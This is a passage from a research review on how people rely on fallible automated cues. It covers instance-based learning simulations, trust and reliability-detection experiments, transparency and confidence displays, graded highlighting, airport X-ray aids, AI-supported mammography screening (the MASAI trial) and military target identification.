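Here *t* is the time since the person encountered that case, and the sum covers every encounter with it. Recent and frequent cases therefore count for more. An encounter 4 time units ago adds 0.5 to the sum and one 100 units ago adds 0.1, so five of the older encounters add as much as one of the recent ones.

The model then lowers the scores of memories that differ from the new case. If the new arrow is based on three sensors, the score drops more for a memory of an arrow based on one sensor than for a memory of an arrow based on two. The model converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average of the remembered outcomes, a step called blending.

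The simulated operator starts with three memories. In one, the instant arrow had three sensors and fresh data, was right, and led to a 3-second search. In another, it had one sensor and old data, was wrong, and led to a 15-second search. In the third, the slow arrow led to an 8-second search. Suppose a new case resembles the good arrow enough to give that memory 80% of the weight and the bad one 20%. The expected search time with the instant arrow is then

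(0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × 15) = 5.4 seconds.

This is less than 8 seconds, so the simulated operator chooses the instant arrow. With equal weights, the expected time would be 9 seconds and it would choose the slow arrow. The break-even weight is 58%, the same threshold as in the time rule, although the model never calculates a threshold.

The simulated operator blends the same memories to get an expected reliability of 80%, and it follows the chosen arrow if it expects the arrow to be right. After the search, it stores the new case. It estimates the arrow's average reliability by blending all of its memories without specifying a case.

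#### How well the model fits

The arrow's true reliability was 70%, but the model's estimates ranged from 77% to 81% and those of the 16 participants from 74% to 82%. Simulated operators who ignored an arrow they had chosen were right to do so 28% to 30% of the time, compared with about 25% for people.

When the display showed both the age of the data and the number of sensors, the arrow would have failed in 81% of the cases where the model's simulated operators rejected it. When the display showed only one of these facts, this fell to about 48%, and the model was worse than people at avoiding bad arrows.

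Blaha and colleagues suggest that people carried over what they had learned in other conditions, while the model started each condition afresh. Later simulations by Lebiere and colleagues support this. When simulated operators worked with both facts first, the 48% rose to 65% with age alone and 74% with sensors alone.

Lebiere and colleagues left the model's parameters at their standard values, so the fit does not come from adjusting them to match the data. But they compared the model only with the experiment it was built to explain, and they did not test whether a different account of learning would fit the data equally well.

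#### Simulated errors early and late

Lebiere and colleagues also used the model to predict how the timing of errors affects use of the instant arrow. They made some otherwise correct arrows wrong, which lowered the arrow's reliability from 70% to about 63%. They either spread the extra errors over the whole session or concentrated them in its first third. The table shows how often operators then chose the slow arrow in these simulations, which involved no human participants.

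| Simulated errors | Age shown | Sensors shown | Both shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra errors | 28% | 32% | 19% |
| Spread out | 40% | 40% | 27% |
| In the first third | 49% | 49% | 34% |

Early errors reduced use of the instant arrow more than the same rate of errors spread out. Errors concentrated in the middle third had much the same effect as spread-out ones, so clustering alone does not explain the difference. Lebiere and colleagues conclude that early errors do more damage because the simulated operators have not yet had enough good experiences to offset them. Operators that avoid the arrow also gain little new experience with it, which probably helps a bad first impression last.

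The effect of early errors on the estimated reliability is unclear. Lebiere and colleagues write that it fell after these errors, but the figures they list, 81% to 83%, are slightly higher than without the extra errors.

In another simulation, the slow arrow failed early instead. Simulated operators then chose it in only 10% to 15% of searches and kept relying heavily on the instant arrow. If people behave the same way, early failures in one source could lead operators to overuse another that has not improved.

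### Stated reliability, experience and feedback

A stated reliability figure is most useful before the operator has seen many cases. After 20 photographs, a 90% reliable cue will typically have made between one and three errors, so an operator relying on experience alone could estimate its reliability at anywhere from 85% to 95%. A figure from 1,000 earlier tests is much more precise, and a few errors should hardly change it. But it applies to the conditions of those tests. If the tests didn't include snow, operators can learn only from new cases that the cue does worse over snow.

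Zhang and colleagues describe a common tendency to underestimate the reliability of fallible aids, but COBALT's participants overestimated the arrow's reliability. This may be because they missed many of the arrow's failures by choosing the slow arrow, whereas people who receive advice on every trial see every error.

People may not track a cue's accuracy even when they get feedback. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) asked 80 people online to judge, with the help of an aid, whether images contained more orange or more blue. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Everyone learned the right answer after each trial.

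Trust stayed roughly level in both groups. People who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even though both groups experienced the same average reliability. This fits the simulation's prediction that early experience has a lasting effect, but avoiding the aid can't explain the effect here because people saw its advice on every trial.

Participants were more accurate when the aid was more reliable. This is weak evidence that they adjusted how much they used it, because anyone who follows an aid at a constant rate will do better when it is right more often. The link was stronger in the group that started with the reliable aid, which suggests that this group followed the aid more.

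People also learn from things that have little to do with the aid's accuracy. In each of 40 trials in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people tried to recognise an image, received an aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Aid failures changed trust more than successes did, and a failure lowered trust more when the person's final answer was wrong than when it was right. The recommendation was equally wrong in both cases, so an operator who catches most of a cue's errors may learn too little from them.

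#### Practice with good habits

Another approach is to make operators start by using an aid well, and let them choose how to use it later. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) had people judge the movement patterns of ships with help from a machine-learning aid. At first, participants had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Later, they could decide how much evidence to collect and how often to use the aid.

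When participants were given the choice, they collected less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, so the habits only partly lasted. They still did better than on unaided trials, but that comparison combines the benefits of the training and the aid, so it does not show how much the training added.

### Noticing an unannounced drop in accuracy

A cue can become less accurate without warning, for instance when the season changes or a sensor gets dirty. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed how large a drop in accuracy has to be before people report it. Their data came from an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches.

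Each participant completed 12 scenarios. A training phase, usually of 60 trials, established the aid's starting reliability of 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 trials, it stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants checked the aid's individual answers and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought its overall reliability had fallen.

The table shows the probability that a typical participant had pressed the button, calculated from Tan and colleagues' fitted model.

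| Starting reliability and trials completed | No drop | 5-point drop | 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, after 40 trials | 7% | 21% | 49% |
| 75%, after 100 trials | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 90%, after 40 trials | 2% | 13% | 53% |
| 90%, after 100 trials | 9% | 55% | 94% |

Even when an aid's reliability dropped by 10 points, people took about 40 trials to reach a 50% chance of reporting a failure. For an aid that started at 90% reliability, the drop that gave a 50% chance of a report was 7.1 points after 60 trials, 5.6 after 80 and 4.6 after 100. Each of these drops adds only four or five errors over its period, so people seem to have reported a failure after about that many more errors than they expected.

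Tan and colleagues emphasise that, in the later trials, reliability had to drop further before participants reported a failure if the aid had started with high reliability. After 100 trials, the drop needed was 4.6 points for the 90% aid and 2.5 for the 75% aid. The smaller figure does not mean better detection, because participants were readier to report a failure with the 75% aid, which makes any drop look easier to detect. When nothing had changed, a typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting a failure with the 75% aid, compared with 9% with the 90% aid.

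Drops in accuracy are easier to distinguish from random variation when the aid starts at 90% than when it starts at 75%. A fall from 90% to 80% doubles the number of errors, while a fall from 75% to 65% increases it by only two-fifths. Consistent with this, participants' likelihood of reporting a drop rose more steeply with its size when the aid had started at 90%.

Much of the delay comes from a shortage of evidence. When a cue's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, it makes an average of two more errors in 20 trials, which could easily be bad luck. If errors occur at random, someone who counted them and reported a failure at the 15th would detect this drop within 100 trials 92% of the time, and would falsely report a failure 7% of the time if accuracy stayed at 90%. The typical participant did about as well.

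Operators who can't check each answer would probably take longer to learn when a cue is likely to be wrong. A drone operator who never searches unmarked photographs would not see any of the cue's misses, so a rise in misses could go unnoticed indefinitely. Regularly checking a random sample of unmarked photographs would reveal the rise. A running count of recent errors would also help, and Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarise an aid's performance over time.

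### Showing the reasons for a recommendation

A display can help an operator judge a single cue by showing how the software reached its answer. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested this with 131 students who chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended the better vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, a fuller display showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account, so a student could see when it had overlooked one.

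| Measure | Brief display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |

The fuller display made students faster and more accurate, but almost entirely because they accepted correct advice more often. They barely improved at catching wrong advice, even though the evidence that it was wrong was on the screen.

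Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, found a similar pattern among 193 people doing much the same task. People rejected correct advice more often when the aid was 65% reliable, and accepted wrong advice more often when it was 90% reliable. More detailed reasons removed the first effect but did not reduce the second. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people monitor a reliable aid less closely. If so, reasons help least when a usually reliable cue is wrong, because operators have stopped reading them.

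### Showing the software's confidence

About half of the students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the aid was right at those rates.

Students followed the aid more often when its advice was labeled high confidence. They accepted 91% of the right advice with that label and rejected 64% of the wrong advice. When the label showed only some confidence, they accepted 87% of the right advice and rejected 74% of the wrong advice. These differences offset each other, and students with the labels were no more accurate overall than students without them.

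The labels could not have helped much in this experiment. Even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than wrong, so a label alone never gave students a reason to overrule the aid. It could only change how much evidence of their own they needed to do so. Students were about 83% accurate in unaided practice. For someone with that accuracy, perfect use of the labels would raise the best possible accuracy from about 86.5% to 88%, according to the shifting-cutoff rule and assuming independent errors. Students moved their cutoffs between the two labels only about a third as far as the rule requires, so they could not have achieved most of this small gain.

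Confidence displays have helped in other tasks. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots received automated advice about ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence showed less automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, many rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right. Low confidence is a reason to check the advice, but it is a reason to reject it only if the advice is more likely to be wrong than right or following it could do serious harm.

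#### When the format makes no difference

In the dot task, Bartlett found that people used the aid inefficiently whether it presented its evidence as numbers, ratings, ratios or words. The format was therefore not the main obstacle to using the aid efficiently.

A better format also had little to add. Weighing the strength of the aid's evidence perfectly would have raised the best possible accuracy only from about 95% to about 96%, and people scored about 90%. Their difficulty was in combining the aid's evidence with their own, which they had to do in their heads with every format.

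### Highlighting graded by probability

Graded highlighting marks places more strongly the more likely they are to contain a target. In a search task, this can guide the eye without making the operator interpret a number. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, compared graded highlighting with ordinary boxes and with no highlighting in seven online experiments.

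In the first four experiments, people looked for handwritten 2s among other digits. The higher the simulated software's estimate that a digit was a 2, the darker the digit appeared. In the third experiment, 41 people found targets faster with this graded shading than with only two shades, one for digits above 50% probability and one for those below. The software was poor at telling 2s from other digits, with a *d′* of 0.75 to 1.25, and the advantage of graded shading was small to moderate.

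In the other three experiments, people searched satellite photographs for McDonald's restaurants. A neural network estimated the probability of a restaurant at each place. The graded version tinted the photograph a stronger red where the probability was higher. The other version drew a red box around each place that scored above 50%. This produced an average of six boxes per photograph, although no photograph contained more than one restaurant.

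The table shows results from the last two experiments, each with 90 people. In the sixth experiment, a buzzer sounded after a wrong click and people could try again. In the seventh, they could answer only once.

| Measure | No highlighting | Boxes | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, repeated tries | 44% | 63% | 71% |
| Time to give up when there was none, repeated tries | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |
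| Restaurants found, one answer | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| *d′*, one answer | 1.90 | 2.49 | 2.70 |

People found the most restaurants with graded highlighting in both experiments. With repeated tries, it also helped them find restaurants that the network had scored below 50%, which had no box. People spent longer on photographs without a restaurant, so the highlighting did not make them give up early.

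The evidence for graded highlighting is weaker when people had only one answer. Both kinds of highlighting led to more false reports than no highlighting, and the advantage of graded highlighting in *d′* was only marginally significant when Kneusel and Mozer calculated it for each person. With either kind, people and the network together did better than the network alone, whose *d′* was about 2.0 to 2.2.

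Grading probably helps by showing searchers where to look first. If there are six identical boxes and one surrounds the target, a searcher who checks them in random order has to inspect an average of 3.5 to find it. Stronger colour on the most likely places shortens that search. In the dot task, people could see all of the evidence at once, so they did not need help deciding where to look. This may be why graded information helped in the search task but not in the dot task.

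The tint also covered places below 50%, which the boxes left out, so some of the benefit may have come from marking more places. Boxes with a lower cutoff, or boxes of varying brightness, would be a fairer comparison. The participants were novices, and many who enrolled did not finish.

Graded highlighting and confidence labels both depend on the software giving accurate probabilities. If the drone unit's software wasn't trained on images of snow, it may give a snow-covered shed a 95% probability of being a truck and mark it in the strongest colour. The operator would then have more reason to believe the cue when it is wrong. Before using such a display in a new place, the unit should check that about 95% of the objects given a 95% probability are trucks.

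## Airport X-ray screening and mammography

Airport screeners dismiss many correct automated marks, and radiologists often accept wrong suggestions, much as participants do in laboratory tasks. A large trial nevertheless found that breast screening with AI detects more cancers than standard screening. The AI in that trial also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, so the result does not show that individual radiologists judged its marks well.

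### Explosives that screeners can and can't recognise

At many airports, a screener has up to 15 seconds to decide whether a bag needs a second search. Explosives detection software can draw a red frame around possibly explosive material in the X-ray image. If the screener makes the final decision, the frame is a location cue.

How much the automated frame helps depends on what screeners can already recognise. They train to spot complete bombs, which have a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge. A bare explosive lacks the other parts and often looks like a harmless lump of organic material. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested screeners at two international airports. The software helped experienced screeners only with bare explosives, but it helped those with less than a year in the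 job find more complete bombs and more bare explosives.

*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* compared three simulated aids in an experiment with 122 screeners. The third represented the first aid switched on for only a quarter of bags. The figures come from *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from CASRA, the Zurich research centre that ran the experiment and supplies training software for screeners.

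| Aid | Explosives marked | False-alarm rate | Alarms that were right | Alarms screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many alarms | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Few false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The last two columns nearly match, but this alone does not show good judgment. They would match just as well if screeners accepted every correct alarm and rejected every wrong one, or if they accepted the same share of alarms at random. The screeners fell between these extremes, accepting correct alarms more often than wrong ones but dismissing about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives when using the first aid.

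They needed less help with complete bombs, finding 79% to 88% of them with each of the three aids, including the one that marked only 21% of explosives. They also cleared most of the false alarms from the first of these aids, so it led to about as many unnecessary searches as the other two.

### Bombs hidden in electronic devices

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) ran a harder test in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*. (Huegli is the same researcher as Hügli in the 2020 experiment.) In this test, 98 working screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives built into laptops and other electrical goods, such as kettles. Of 384 images, 16 contained a bomb. The aid marked 12 of these and gave 34 false alarms.

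One group worked without the aid and saw the devices in separate trays. The other two had the aid, with the devices either in trays or inside packed bags. The third row of the table follows from the first two.

| Measure, with the aid | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Marked bombs found | 58% | 46% |
| Unmarked bombs found | 40% | 18% |
| All bombs found | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs marked by the aid | 75% | 75% |

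When devices were in trays, screeners found more bombs with the aid than without it and took about as long to inspect. But they also made nearly twice as many false alarms, so part of the gain may have come from being more willing to reject bags. No group searched packed bags without the aid, so the experiment cannot show whether the aid helped with those.

Huegli and colleagues attribute the missed unmarked bombs to over-reliance on the aid, but the evidence for this is weak. Screeners with the aid missed 60% of the unmarked bombs in trays, but the unaided group's overall detection rate was below the 54% in the table, so it must have missed more than 46% of the bombs. The task was already very difficult, and the lack of an alarm may have made it only slightly harder. The bombs missed because screeners dismissed an alarm are a clearer loss, since the aid had marked them with a red frame.

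### Marks that draw attention away from another threat

Explosives-detection software can also mark a harmless object in a bag that contains a gun or knife elsewhere. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, studied this with 99 screeners. The aid marked 48 of 64 bombs and drew 32 wrong frames in 534 images. The wrong frames were all in harmless bags for one group and all in bags with a gun or knife elsewhere for another. A third group saw equal numbers of both.

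All three groups found 90% to 93% of the bombs, well above the aid's 75%, and typically took about 3.4 seconds. The bombs were ordinary ones whose parts screeners could recognise. No group worked without the aid, so the experiment does not show how much the aid contributed.

The two groups that saw wrong frames in bags with a gun or knife missed knives about 8 percentage points more often. This is surprising for the group whose wrong frames always came with another threat, because those screeners had good reason to keep looking once they had decided that a framed object was harmless. Nobody had told them how often a wrong frame would come with another threat, although they had completed 66 practice images with feedback.

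Distraction by the frame probably isn't the whole explanation. Half of the knives in that group had a wrong frame elsewhere in the image, compared with a quarter in the mixed group. If distraction were the only cause, the mixed group should have lost about half as much, but it did no better. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners find inconsistent errors harder to adapt to. Chance differences between the groups may also have contributed.

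CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) recommends inspecting the whole image after every alarm. This adds little work when an inspection takes a few seconds, and it also guards against stopping the search early after rejecting a mark.

### Sending every marked bag to a second search

Airports can prevent screeners from dismissing alarms by sending every marked bag directly to a second search. In the 2018 experiments, this led to better detection than letting screeners judge the marks, with slightly more false alarms.

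The effect could be large for bombs in electronic devices. The aid marked 75% of these bombs. If the second search found all the marked bombs, and screeners still found the same share of the unmarked ones, detection would rise from 54% to 85% for trays and from 39% to about 80% for packed bags. These are rough estimates, because screeners might inspect unmarked images differently under such a rule.

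Acting on every automated alarm leads to more searches. In *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, a 2025 study, inspectors and a detection program judged the same 33,819 images, and an expert then reviewed the answers. The inspectors caught 90% of the images that called for a search and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, while the program caught 96% and wrongly flagged 20%. Searching whenever either raised an alarm would have caught every threat the expert identified, but it would also have wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless images.

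That perfect score is probably too high. If the inspectors' and the program's errors were independent, about 33 of the 8,627 threats should have gotten past both, but the results list none. The expert may have overlooked threats that both had cleared.

According to CASRA, a checkpoint can probably search 5% of bags without extra staff, but searching 20% is impractical. The rule therefore suits an aid with few false alarms. Newer scanners that produce three-dimensional images may have a low enough false alarm rate.

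Under this rule, nobody has to judge whether a mark is right before the bag is searched. Screeners still have to inspect the images for guns, knives and unmarked bombs. Screening checked luggage can involve even less human judgment. *Detecting Bombs in X-Ray Images of Hold Baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Mendes and Schwaninger, 2019) examines a system in which screeners see only the bags that the machine flags, so they cannot overrule it when it clears a bag.

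### How radiologists respond to wrong suggestions

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues showed that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on the standard BI-RADS scale. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

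The last column weights the first two by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions among those 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A radiologist who always accepted the suggestion would have scored 70%. Only the very experienced group did better, and only slightly. Like the students who used Warden and colleagues' arrow, the other two groups accepted most wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones.

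The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so it does not show how many of these errors radiologists would have made without advice. A wrong rating is also not necessarily a missed cancer. The problem may not be specific to machines. Sánchez describes another experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert.

Radiologists can also miss a cancer because the software doesn't mark it. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI. Unlike the airport experiment, this study compared the same readers on the same cases, so it is better evidence that the absence of a mark makes readers less likely to find a cancer. The size of the effect is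 uncertain because the study had only ten readers and a small set of cases.

The software can still improve detection overall despite such a loss. Suppose it marks 90% of cancers, and readers' detection rate for the unmarked 10% falls by 32 percentage points. Readers then miss 3.2 more cancers in every 100. The marks make up for this if they raise the detection rate for marked cancers by about 3.6 percentage points.

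### Tests with too many targets and too many errors

Researchers put far more targets into these tests than professionals see at work, because they would otherwise need thousands of images to measure detection. In the 2025 airport experiment, 24% of images contained a threat, compared with about 2% to 4% at checkpoints. Most of the threats at checkpoints are fake, because airports project stored images of weapons and bombs onto X-ray images of real bags and also run covert tests.

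*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that people find fewer threats when threats are rare because they raise their cutoff for reporting one. Tests in which threats are common therefore probably overstate how well people detect them at work.

Alarms are more believable in the experiments than at a checkpoint because more of the images contain a target. In the 2020 experiment, 30% of the first automated aid's alarms were correct, but at a checkpoint where 1% to 2% of images contain a real or simulated explosive, only 4% to 8% would be. Screeners may therefore dismiss even more correct alarms at work than in the experiments. If they do, the experiments understate the benefit of searching every bag the aid marks, although nearly all of those searches would find nothing.

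In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the software's suggestions after the first ten were wrong, far more than from systems in clinical use. This high error rate exaggerates how often wrong advice would mislead a radiologist in a day's work. It may also understate how readily a radiologist would accept any one wrong suggestion, because people who see frequent errors have more reason to be suspicious.

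### When the software enters the reading

Breast-screening programmes can bring in AI at three points. They differ in whether anyone has to follow a cue.

| When AI is used | What it does | Does a person have to judge a cue? |
|---|---|---|
| During reading | Marks suspicious areas on the image | Yes, for every mark |
| After a first reading | Raises cases that the readers may have missed | Yes, but only for the cases it raises |
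| Before reading | Decides how many people read the image, or whether anyone does | Only if readers can see its score or marks |

When marks appear during reading, the reader has to judge each mark and also keep searching the unmarked areas. Most laboratory experiments study this problem.

Showing an AI result only after the first reading keeps the readers' own opinions independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a conference of radiologists even if neither reader had selected it. The researchers preferred this arrangement to conventional reading. It can't make the first readers less attentive to unmarked areas, because they see no marks, but it doesn't reduce their work unless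 the AI replaces one of them.

The conference members still have to decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. They know that they may be seeing the case only because the AI flagged it, so they can defer to the AI or dismiss it too easily. But they face that choice in far fewer cases than readers who see marks on every suspicious image.

Software that sorts images before people read them mostly allocates human attention. If it sends a mammogram to one radiologist instead of two and that radiologist doesn't see the score, the radiologist has no cue to follow, but a software error can still remove the second chance to find a cancer. If the radiologist sees a low score, it acts as a "no target" message.

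### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on AI in mammography comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which AI both sorted mammograms and marked suspicious areas on them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports its final result. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists.

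The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but were diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
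| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled for more tests | 2.2% | 2.0% |

Sánchez gives the detection and recall figures, with the recall rates taken from an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women. AI-supported screening also cut the reading workload by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, only about 12% of the mammograms in the AI group were read by two radiologists.

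The interval-cancer result shows that AI reduced the workload without causing many more missed cancers. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its requirement to rule out a 20% increase, but it did not establish a decrease.

The share of cancers detected rose mostly because screening found more cancers. The AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the share detected would still have risen to about 78%. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

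Better reading of mammograms can prevent only some interval cancers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw no sign of cancer in 69% of cases.

### Did radiologists judge the marks well?

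MASAI tested the whole screening system, so it can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the sorting. The marks may have helped radiologists see cancers, but the sorting also gave them information about which women were more likely to have cancer and concentrated their effort on those women. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) found that the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers detected at screening in another group of women. If the same was true in MASAI, radiologists detected cancer in about 1 in 20 women with a top score and 1 in 1,000 of the rest.

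A radiologist who knows the score should therefore require much less evidence to recall a woman from the first group, even if the software marks nothing on the image. Higher detection could come from this change in the cutoff, from the marks, or from radiologists having more time for difficult cases. To separate these effects, a trial would need to sort mammograms the same way for everyone but show the marks and scores to only some radiologists.

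The trial results also don't include how often radiologists dismissed correct marks or accepted wrong ones. They could have made both errors often and still found more cancers than the standard group. Conversely, the poor results in the reader experiments do not show that a screening programme with AI will detect fewer cancers.

Other programmes have reported similar gains. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), written by an expert panel, cites one study in which detection rose by 17%, false positives fell by 32% and reading workload fell by 34%. In another, detection rose by 18% and the share of recalled women who had cancer rose by 20%. Neither study was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gains.

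Results from one version of the software may not carry over to the next. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. A programme that switched to the newer version would send more of these cancers to two readers. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, so the upgrade may do little to help detect the cancers that screening misses.

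## Military target identification

Unlike breast-screening programmes, which eventually find out which women had cancer, military units may never find out whether a truck they destroyed was military or civilian. Experiments therefore provide more evidence about how people use automated cues to find and identify targets than about how often those cues lead to mistaken attacks in war.

### Detecting, identifying and deciding

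When software marks an object in a drone photograph as a military truck, a unit may attack it only if the object is a truck, it belongs to the enemy's forces, and the attack is lawful in the circumstances.

Suppose the software marks 100 objects, of which 95 are trucks. If 76 of those trucks belong to the enemy, and attacking 10 of the 76 would cause excessive harm to nearby civilians, only 66 of the marked objects are lawful targets. A developer who tested only detection would report that 95% of the marks are correct.

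*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), which summarises a Canadian defence research project, lists the stages as detect, classify, recognise, identify and act. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* uses a fictional war to show the gap between these stages. In it, algorithms scanning satellite images flag 12 sites of unusual activity, including one where unmarked trucks come and go. The trucks are there, so the flag is accurate, but it doesn't show who is driving them or why.

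Software errors can do more harm when the software recommends an action than when it only organises information. In 2007 Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people choose which units should attack which targets in a simulated command task. One aid only organised the relevant information, while others recommended pairings, and each was right 60% or 80% of the time. At 80%, wrong advice reduced accuracy more when the aid recommended pairings. At 60%, wrong advice reduced accuracy with either kind of aid. People who receive only organised information still have to choose for themselves, which may be why they caught more of the errors when the aid was right 80% of the time.

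### Finding soldiers in photographs

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments for the US Army in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs of Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma. Half of the photographs contained a soldier, and students saw each photograph for three-quarters of a second.

In one experiment, students saw an aid's answer before giving their own. They knew the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. Their error rate was 27% when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right, so Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that misuse was more common than disuse.

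Those two rates don't establish misuse, because even an ideal operator accepts many wrong cues. If they are treated as ordinary error rates, students corrected 73% of the aid's wrong answers and overrode 13% of its right ones, a ratio of 5.6. By the earlier rule for location cues, this is better than copying the aid only if the aid is right less than about 85% of the time. Students with the 60% and 75% aids were therefore probably right to keep using their own judgment, while those with the 90% aid probably gave it too little weight. The calculation is rough because the published rates combine all three groups and come from a signal detection analysis.

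In related experiments, students answered before they saw the aid's answer. Some were later told how many errors they and the aid had made. All the students then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly chosen photographs, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Of the students who knew the aid had done far better, 81% still chose their own answers. In one experiment, nearly a quarter of the participants said they made their choice because they trusted the aid less than themselves.

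Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast to the order, since students who answered first could not use the aid as a shortcut. But the first experiment also measured accuracy on each photograph, while the later ones measured a single choice between two sets of answers. The wrong choice cost little. A student who was right 80% of the time and turned down an aid that was right 90% of the time gave up an average of 50 cents, and may have accepted that loss in order to be paid for their own work.

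### Friend-or-foe aids

Some soldiers carry rifles that can send a laser signal to a transponder on another soldier's helmet. A reply identifies that person as a friend, but no reply means "unknown", because the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder isn't working.

Suppose a patrol meets 60 friendly soldiers, 30 civilians and 10 enemies, and that nine in ten friendly transponders work. The aid identifies 54 friends and returns "unknown" for the other 46 people. Only 10 of those 46, or 22%, are enemies. The aid helps prevent friendly fire, but a soldier who treated "unknown" as "enemy" would mostly shoot civilians.

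In a 2009 study, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested a simulated version of this aid with 24 people. They varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants how reliable it was. To measure reliance, they used the share of enemies and the payoffs to calculate the best cutoff for shooting, then compared it with the cutoff that participants actually used.

People who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their cutoffs more appropriately than the others, who had trouble estimating it. Bryant reports that people who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but believing it was reliable was not closely related to relying on it. These correlations are imprecise because there were only 24 participants.

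A later experiment in the same project tested ways to display the aid's reliability. People distinguished friends from enemies better when a graphic faded as reliability fell, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both the identification and its reliability. Changing the format made little difference in the dot task.

Expectations can also move the cutoff. In another of the project's experiments, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. They reported more enemies when the briefing warned of a general threat, but they did not identify significantly more of the real ones, and there was weak evidence that they mistook more friends and neutrals for enemies. After such a warning, an operator already needs less evidence to shoot when a cue arrives.

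### Labels in a decision to shoot

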